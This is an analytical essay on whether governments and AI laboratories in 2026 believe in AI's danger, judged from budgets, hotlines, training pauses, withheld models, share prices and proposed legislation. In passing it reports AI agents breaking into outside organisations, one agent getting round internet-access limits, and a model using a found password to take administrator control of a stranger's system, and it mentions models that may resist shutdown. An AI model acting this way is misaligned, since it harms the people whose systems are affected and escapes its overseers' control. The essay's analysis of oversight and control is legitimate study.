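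The ratios are rough, because the sums cover different periods and the British ones are additions to existing budgets. The Army's drones, whose price comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), may contain little AI, and scientists in every field will use the supercomputer. The American figure is the least reliable, because it leaves out work outside the institute's budget. American intelligence agencies also screen frontier models before release, under a voluntary arrangement described by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, and what they spend on this is secret. Screening also gives those agencies an early look at what the models can do, which would interest an official who thought only about power.

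A gap of 40 to 1 is weaker evidence than it appears to be that governments believe far more in AI's power than in its danger.

### Why a small safety budget may hide a large fear

Governments, like chief executives, can neglect harm to outsiders. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so a British government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore more than 99 per cent of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, and might hope that other countries would pay for the research. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, came close to saying this in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), where he argued that no country can meet these challenges alone, partly because anyone can download increasingly capable models.

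This explanation accounts for little by itself. If the government values each British life at £2 million, roughly the figure it uses to judge road-safety schemes, the lives of all 69 million Britons are worth £138 trillion. Spending £120 million is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, even counting only British lives. If officials thought the money would lower that chance by one in 10,000, they would value that reduction at about £14 billion, more than a hundred times what it cost, and should be looking for ways to spend much more.

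So if officials do see a serious danger, they probably also doubt, with some reason, that more money would reduce it much. AISI has just over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and can't quickly hire many more with the right skills. It can find a flaw in an American model but can't forbid the model's release. In October Narayan could only appeal to the companies: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, told TVW that nobody knows how to build it safely. An official who agreed might see little point in paying for more tests, and might prefer a treaty.

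Governments also neglect dangers they acknowledge. For years before Covid-19, Britain's national risk register ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats, yet hospitals ran short of protective equipment within weeks of the outbreak. Fear does sometimes lead governments to spend heavily, so low spending on AI safety is some evidence that they don't strongly fear AI. But low spending alone doesn't show whether a government sees no danger or sees one and is putting off action.

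### Planning for an emergency

The same British Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is a tenth of what the Army got for drones, but more than any other item in the package, it suggests that the government takes loss of control seriously. Britain already has police and cyber-defence units, and would have little use for a separate one if it thought AI would always obey its operators.

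The government has also started to plan for such incidents. The Cabinet Office expects that a major one "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are used to. It is considering how operators of essential services should report near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should deal with AI loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government is only considering these measures, so it has committed itself to little. The plans are also compatible with a limited fear, since an official who thinks extinction is a fantasy still has reason to support the unit if she expects a swarm of agents to shut down hospitals for a week.

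China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as events that need monitoring and prevention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities expect AI emergencies worse than ordinary software failures. But its abstract also says that the mechanisms for preventing and warning of such emergencies are still under development.

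The plan also covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics, terrorism and what it calls mass incidents, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*. Adding one more item to such a long list takes almost no effort. The guidelines that China's cybersecurity standards body issued for AI services that September show more clearly what officials mean by AI security. They sort incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grade their severity partly by business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). In China, "content security" includes keeping forbidden political material off the internet. If the party worries about chatbots criticising its leaders, it has reason to make an AI emergency plan even if it doesn't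 worry about loss of control.

China's economic plans contain the same mixture. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "safe and orderly" development, while the AI Plus initiative, which the plan makes a national priority, aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The plan also calls for "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence, a phrase that AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes as deliberately cautious. The 90 per cent target is strong evidence that Beijing believes in AI's power. "Orderly" might refer to preventing catastrophe, but it could equally refer to preventing unemployment or wasteful local government spending on data centres.

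### A hotline for AI incidents

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November.

A hotline is cheap, so the cost of this one is almost no evidence of how dangerous governments think AI is, but its purpose is better evidence. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company without anyone having told them to, Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, notes that it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that it had not attacked on purpose. A hotline for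 explaining that an AI acted without orders is useful only to governments that think their AI might do so.

Even so, the channel may serve other purposes. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. If the governments mostly use it to complain about theft and spying, it will be one more response to the danger from a rival. The leaders could also fear that a misread hack could start a war, while expecting AI itself to do nothing worse than embarrass them.

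Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents also agreed at their November meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement, so the agreement commits them to even less than the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons.

### Safety rules with other purposes

Many of these measures would make sense even without concern about catastrophe. The British Treasury said that its security package would give investors "confidence to build here" and help businesses adopt AI. The trade association techUK asked for more money for AISI in its submission before the Budget, which suggests that it did not expect the spending to hurt its members. It called the increase "a welcome win" because the institute gives Britain credibility abroad.

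Ordinary security concerns explain much of the rest. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world took websites offline two days before the Treasury's announcement, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. After that, a government would want better cyber defences even if every AI system had done exactly what its operators asked.

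Legislators often put consumer protection and catastrophic AI risk in the same bill. Utah's HB 286, which Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed for 2026, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee passed the bill without dissent, but the vote does not show how many members were thinking about rogue AI and how many about teenagers' safety.

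### Whose belief a state's conduct shows

The Utah bill died after the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's author and the president are both Republicans. If the United States had a single belief about AI's danger, that belief would have to explain both the bill and its defeat.

The federal government disagrees with the states about AI laws more generally. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, later estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through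 higher tax revenue from faster growth. The vote doesn't show that senators would give up that much to keep state laws, since few would probably believe the estimate, which rests on the association's own assumptions. They also had many reasons to protect state laws that had nothing to do with catastrophe.

The federal government is just as divided. Lawmakers from both parties want to stop chip sales that the Commerce Department approved. More than two dozen members of the House have joined a new AI safety caucus, and one Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Officials also tend to see the problem that their own office is responsible for. The political scientist Graham Allison made this argument about the Cuban missile crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains government decisions as the result of bargaining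 between officials with different jobs and interests.

Combining the officials' views doesn't always produce a single belief either. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no reasonable voting procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgements on connected questions, even if each voter is consistent. Suppose three ministries must decide whether to fund a system that detects escaped AI agents, and each will support the system only if it thinks both that AI could escape control and that the system would help.

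| | Could AI escape control? | If it did, would this system help? | Pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Defence ministry | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The government doesn't buy the system, although most ministers think AI could escape and most think the system would help. An observer who treated the government as one person would wrongly conclude that a majority doubted the danger or that a majority doubted the remedy. If the cabinet had voted on the two questions separately and acted on the results, it would have bought the system without any minister changing her mind.

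The power to block a decision also makes laws a less reliable guide to what a government believes. From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If Congress passed binding rules on frontier models and Trump vetoed them, then without an override the United States would still have no such law because of the president's judgement, even though most of Congress disagreed with it.

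## Delays, withheld models and calls for binding limits at the laboratories

The chief executive of an AI laboratory can postpone a training run or withhold a finished model without approval from Congress, but the company then loses time or sales. Belief in AI's power alone gives her little reason to do either, so such decisions are better evidence than data centres or chip controls of whether she fears AI itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both made several of these decisions in 2026, and critics have offered commercial explanations for most of them.

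### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Under the new version it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In August Senator Bernie Sanders still quoted the old promise in a letter asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, which the blogger Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

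Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop alone is only slight evidence against belief in danger. Someone who fears AI but thinks stopping alone is futile has good reason to drop such a promise, and so does someone without the fear. A company that never meant to keep the promise could have left it in place and ignored it, which would have drawn less criticism. But California's SB 53 had just begun to require large developers to publish their safety policies, and Anthropic was months from filing to sell shares, so a promise it expected to break had become a legal risk.

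OpenAI first had to apply its version of the promise in August. It had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of a model that reached a "critical" level of danger until strong safeguards were in place. When it could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached that level for hacking, it restricted work on the model. It released Astra in September but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are strong enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise or interpreted it loosely.

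### What the laboratories stopped

The table lists the main acts of restraint. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported what triggered the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters gave the test result behind that decision. Details of Anthropic's November measures come from Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* and UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Reinforcement learning, in the second row, is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

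| When, in 2026 | What the company did | For how long | Stated reason | Cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | About four months | Mythos was too good at finding software flaws | Amodei: "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months | That the public could not buy it |
| August | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack | No figure | Very little |
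| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Better alignment and security, after its models had broken into three organisations | No figure | Very little |
| Late September | OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards | An agent had got round limits on internet access | "Real competitive cost", no figure | Very little |
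| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date | In tests it did not reliably stay within its permissions | Lost sales, no figure | That the model is not on sale |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and protection against theft | Amodei: "very substantial" | Neither the old date nor the new one |
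| November | Anthropic held back some advanced models and limited its own use of one | Until safeguards and monitoring improve | The models did not meet its standards for more capable systems | No figure | That the models are not on sale |
| From 30 November | Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Time to examine the model first | Probably small | Nothing |

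Each measure restrains only the company that adopted it, so none of them is a way to hold back a competitor. (The suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June doesn't belong in the table, because the Trump administration imposed it, according to *AI #173*.)

Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

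### OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke out

OpenAI had strong reasons to pause in August whatever it believed about catastrophe. Its agents had broken into another company. Sanders called the break-in a clear violation of federal law and warned that senators would act if the laboratories did not. A company that thought AI was powerful but safe in the long run would still want to avoid a second break-in and the lawsuits and new rules that might follow. The pause also lasted only two weeks. For both reasons, it is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear a catastrophe.

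The September pause is harder to explain by legal exposure alone. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. That was a much smaller offence than breaking into Hugging Face, yet OpenAI responded with a much wider pause. The smaller offence gave less reason to worry about lawsuits, but it would still concern anyone worried about control, because agents were still getting past the barriers meant to contain them.

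The Associated Press, however, linked the same pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). If those incidents were the reason, fear of prosecution or regulation explains the pause about as well as fear of AI does.

OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for purely commercial reasons, since customers want software that follows instructions. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, though the arrival of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made the timing worse for the company.

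An accident can be a rival explanation for a pause, but it can also change what people believe. Executives who had thought loss of control a remote possibility may have reconsidered after the Hugging Face accident. The pauses fit both that change of mind and embarrassment, and their timing is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic's longest delay came before the summer's accidents. According to Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog that is very critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He estimated the cost months later, while defending the company's record, so he had reason to make it sound large. But four months is a long time in an industry where, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

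The stated danger was that criminals would use Mythos to find flaws in software. That is a fear of misuse, which follows from belief in AI's power. Selling the model to everyone could also have made Anthropic partly responsible for any damage they did. The delay would be stronger evidence of belief in danger if Anthropic had feared what Mythos might do without instructions.

Withholding a model can also advertise it. Scientific American described sceptics who see such announcements as business strategy, and noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after confidentially filing to sell shares. The blog Tech Trenches traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full and Amodei led the research team that had built it. The blogger admits having no proof that anyone timed the warnings to coincide with product launches or financing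 rounds. One or the other came every few weeks in 2026, so most warnings would have fallen near one by chance.

A desire for publicity explains why Anthropic announced Mythos better than it explains why the company withheld the model for so long. Anthropic could have called Mythos frighteningly capable and still put it on sale a month later.

### A delay that nobody outside could see

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most useful case of the year because, if Amodei's account is true, the delay can't be damage control. In his essay of 30 November, he wrote that the company had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, without any safety or security incident or credible concern about one.

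Amodei claimed only that no new incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus in October that four of its models had reached real computer systems outside their tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake. One model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to a stranger's system and changed its settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape oversight.

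The first objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original plan for November and none will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained to Fortune (2026) about the summer's pauses and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of decisions each company makes as it goes along.

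A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Smaller research projects are continuing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more, so chips are scarce enough to make this plausible. Another reader replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

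Anthropic probably did delay pretraining a new model. It had told investors in a prospectus on 26 October that the delay was more than a month. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

But the two documents give different reasons. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it wanted better protection against the theft of its model weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same account. Amodei's essay also cites the quality of the model's alignment. Any company that expected its next model to be valuable would guard it against theft, whatever it thought of the danger. The prospectus may have left out other reasons, but the one Anthropic gave there, under threat of legal liability, does not require a belief in AI's danger.

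The six-week delay gave competitors some time to catch up. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. These are upper estimates of the loss, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, which might save some of the lost time later. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, which could increase the loss.

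The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe in AI's danger. For the invented laboratory, a delay that gave up a lot had a likelihood ratio of 4, and one that gave up little had a ratio of about 1.3. A ratio near 2 seems fair for Anthropic's delay, because the company probably lost significant time, but protecting its property was part of the reason and outsiders can't confirm how much time it lost.

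### The shares that rose on the news

Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay was published. If investors thought the delay would gain Anthropic more in reputation than it lost in time, a company that did not fear AI would have made the same choice. The rise has therefore been used to argue that the delay was not a sacrifice.

Reports of the rise in Anthropic's shares differ because they describe different times of day. The shares had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* has them opening at $96.62 on Monday and trading at $98.85 at the time of writing, up 7.6 per cent, which matches the "about 7%" that Tech Trenches reported for the morning. They closed at $106.45, a full-day rise that the Associated Press puts at $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

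| Time | Share price | Change from Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | $91.88 | – |
| Monday, before the market opened | – | More than 3% |
| Monday's opening | $96.62 | 5.2% |
| During Monday's trading | $98.85 | 7.6% |
| Monday's close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, added Anthropic to its main global ones at Monday's close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index have to hold its members, so they had to buy Anthropic's shares. Such funds usually buy as close as they can to the moment of the change. More than half of the day's rise and more than four-fifths of its trading came after the price had reached $98.85, which fits purchases by index funds better than a response to an essay that traders had read in the morning.

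The shares were also rising before anyone could have read the essay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that they had gained about 11 per cent on Friday and were up more than 3 per cent before Monday's opening. It appeared about 15 minutes before Lotz (2026) broke the news on Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

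The index may not explain everything. MSCI had announced the change about ten days earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a report in Chinese, credits the index, favourable broker ratings and the essay. It suggests that Amodei's safety plans eased some investors' worries about how the company develops its models.

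The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so Monday's price could respond only to what the essay added, such as the delay's exact length, the 14-day wait and the proposals for legislation.

The loss would have been hard to see in the share price in any case. The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so there were about 18 billion shares, worth about $1.66 trillion on Friday evening. If the delay made all of the company's future profits arrive six weeks late, and investors require 15 per cent a year, the company would lose about 1.6 per cent of its value, or $26 billion. Monday's rise added about $260 billion. A loss of 1.6 per cent could easily go unnoticed when the shares can gain 11 per cent on a day without major safety news.

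The loss would be larger if customers left for a competitor's better model and stayed there. The rise is evidence that the delay wasn't ruinous, because investors would probably have noticed if it had been. It can't show that the delay cost nothing, let alone that it was profitable.

### Limits on a laboratory's own use of its models

Anthropic announced two further measures on 30 November that attracted less attention and bear more directly on loss of control. It delayed full internal use of one advanced model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. It also began the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

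Customers don't benefit when a laboratory delays its own use of a new model. Laboratories use their best models to write code and run experiments, so a company that trusted its models completely would start using each one on the day it was ready. It has a reason to wait if the model might deceive its supervisors or pass its faults on to a successor. Amodei calls the wait a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. He may also have wanted to impress regulators, which was possible only because he published the decision.

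The wait probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly. If a new model made its researchers 20 per cent faster than the previous one did (an invented figure), they would lose 20 per cent of a 14-day wait, or 2.8 days of work. Under the same assumption, they would lose 12 to 18 days in the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier laboratory.

These losses grow as AI does more of the research. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimate supports Amodei's claim that AI now accelerates its own development, although Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most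 of the evidence METR found most informative.

The 14-day rule has the same weakness as the pretraining delay. Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and Tech Trenches found no promise in the essay to log which projects use the new model. The outside evaluators embedded in Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices could check, but Mowshowitz says that neither company gives them the full employee-like access it promised.

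### What the laboratories want imposed on everyone

The calls for common limits began in late July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

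Signing was easy because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, to avoid the far greater acceleration they expect once AI systems do all the research. Chief scientists and company founders also signed, so ordinary employees ran little risk of annoying their managers.

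Some signatories gave reasons more alarming than the statement. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 per cent, but stressed how rough the number was. That is well above Amodei's figure, and an employee has no obvious commercial reason to publish such an estimate.

In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, the 60-to-90-day speed limit, and a power to block models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. He had asked for much less in January, when he called a transparency law "the right place to start". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected at the time that such gradual steps were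 too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two.

Altman and Brockman made two proposals on the same day. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limit could rise over time. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested judging capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means a better model.

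It would be strange for a company that believed only in AI's power to want a cap on intelligence, since the cap would limit the product its investors are paying for. But OpenAI named no level, date or enforcer for the cap. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company gave up slightly more by agreeing to publish its progress on perplexity, which competitors would like to know. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* presents this as a step towards common benchmarks. Outsiders could follow one measure of the company's pace, though they would have to trust its figures.

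### Who would gain from the rules

The charge of regulatory capture rests first on the cost of compliance. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. A hypothetical bill of $500 million a year would take 0.6 per cent of revenue from a company earning $81 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in October, and 25 per cent from one earning $2 billion. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share sale can afford these costs and a laboratory trying to reach the frontier can't.

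Amodei's proposals would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier, however, so most start-ups would pay nothing. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies. The burden would fall on companies about to reach the frontier, which must already spend billions on computing power, so an extra $500 million would matter much less to them than to a small company. The rules might still discourage a few newcomers, but they would be an inefficient way to shut out competitors.

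A company writing rules for its own benefit would gain more from two other clauses, one overriding stricter state laws and the other protecting companies from lawsuits if they had complied with the federal rules. Amodei rejects both in his essay. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic and thinks its idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", strongly agrees with him on both points.

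The best evidence for capture is a draft bill that Anthropic did not publish. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been showing it to congressional staff, and the full 37 pages surfaced three days later. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would undo parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would change that wording.

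In Jervis's terms, the draft is closer to an index than the essay is, because its writers did not expect the public to read it. It is therefore better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was seeking in October. But it doesn't show that the company feared AI less than it claimed. Its lobbyists may have asked for what a Congress friendly to the industry would pass, and the elections that gave Democrats large majorities came after the draft and before the essay. A company might have started with a modest draft in October whether it wanted strong rules or weak ones.

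Amodei's five elements also differ in how much they would constrain Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release. Anthropic also already writes risk reports and admits evaluators, so a law that required only these things would change little for the company. The speed limit would force it to wait four to six times as long as it now does voluntarily, and the power to block training could stop its most important project. Asking for these two is therefore better evidence of belief in danger than asking for the other three.

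A company that voluntarily waits 14 days but proposes a rule of 60 to 90 may be sincere and think that waiting alone achieves little. Or it may be asking for a strict rule because it doesn't expect to get one.

Critics of the employees' statement, like Sacks, objected that the laboratories could stop without Washington's help. Competition law partly answers this, since companies that agreed to delay their products could face an antitrust case, but any one laboratory could still stop alone. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who supports the statement, has suggested a narrow exemption under the Defense Production Act to let laboratories coordinate slowdowns.

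Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks one of the laboratories should stop. He denies that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the present danger is so great that continuing is bad even for the company that does it, and that the first to stop would make it easier for others to follow. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the next models are. Irving and Amodei disagree about how competitors would respond as well as about the size of the risk, so Amodei's refusal to stop doesn't show that he thinks the risk is small.

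Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will be easier to interpret than the essay. Tech Trenches found no bill, sponsor or committee attached to the proposed speed limit, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the company is also asking legislators for it in private.

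## Safety staff, resignations and statements to investors

A laboratory that asks Congress for limits gives up nothing until Congress agrees. When it assigns chips and researchers to safety, it immediately has fewer for developing its next model. Its employees can give up more by resigning, and its executives take a legal risk whenever they sign a statement to investors.

### Chips and researchers for safety

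In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

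The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its capacity every year, the team's 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year, 7 per cent in the second, 2 per cent in the third and less than 1 per cent in the fourth. A company that believed in AI's power but not its danger could have made such a promise to attract researchers like Leike, and keeping it would have taken fairly little of its computing power. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke it anyway, and whoever allocated the chips evidently thought the work less urgent than the two men who led it did.

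Anthropic's one published figure is that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety. The figure comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters described in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. The company did not disclose its total spending on safety. One week may not be typical, and the figure leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power must have been lower. Even so, 6 per cent of what Anthropic used for research in 2026 could easily be more chips than OpenAI promised in 2023.

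During 2026 Anthropic also moved dozens, and later more than 100, of its technical employees to safety work. If each employee cost $2 million a year, a figure assumed for illustration, 100 of them would cost $200 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. The larger sacrifice is what those employees would have contributed to the next model, which outsiders can't measure.

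The table shows what is known about four developers. The OpenAI staff count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in the company's governance division. The number of teams at Anthropic comes from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

| | Staff working on safety | Computing power for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 people on the dangers of human-level AI in August 2024, down from about 30 | 20 per cent of the 2023 stock promised, much less delivered |
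| Anthropic | About 60 teams on threats, safeguards and economic effects in November 2025; more than 100 technical employees moved to safety in 2026 | About 6 per cent of research computing in one week of July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | A team on the dangers of human-level AI, which grew by 39 per cent in 2023 | – |
| Meta | A "responsible AI" team until November 2023, when Meta moved most of its members to product teams | – |

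These figures are not enough to rank the four companies, because they cover different dates and different kinds of work, and each company decides for itself what to call safety. Anthropic's 60 teams, for example, include people who study the labour market.

A more basic problem is that much safety work is also good for business. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They meant it as a step towards systems that do what people want, and five years later it helped to make ChatGPT polite and useful enough to sell. A company with no fear of AI would have paid for that research if it had foreseen the result. Guarding a model's weights likewise protects the company's property as well as the public.

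Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it wasn't clear how much money its safety spending would bring in, but also that the market would reward companies that build reliable and secure systems. Research that customers would never notice, such as testing whether a model conceals its goals from its supervisors, would be better evidence of belief in danger. A published share for that work alone would be more useful than any of the figures in the table.

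### Whether the laboratories that warn most do most

If warnings about AI's dangers were only marketing, we would expect the companies that issue them to be no more careful than the ones that don't. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, had outside experts grade the safety practices of the main developers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control.

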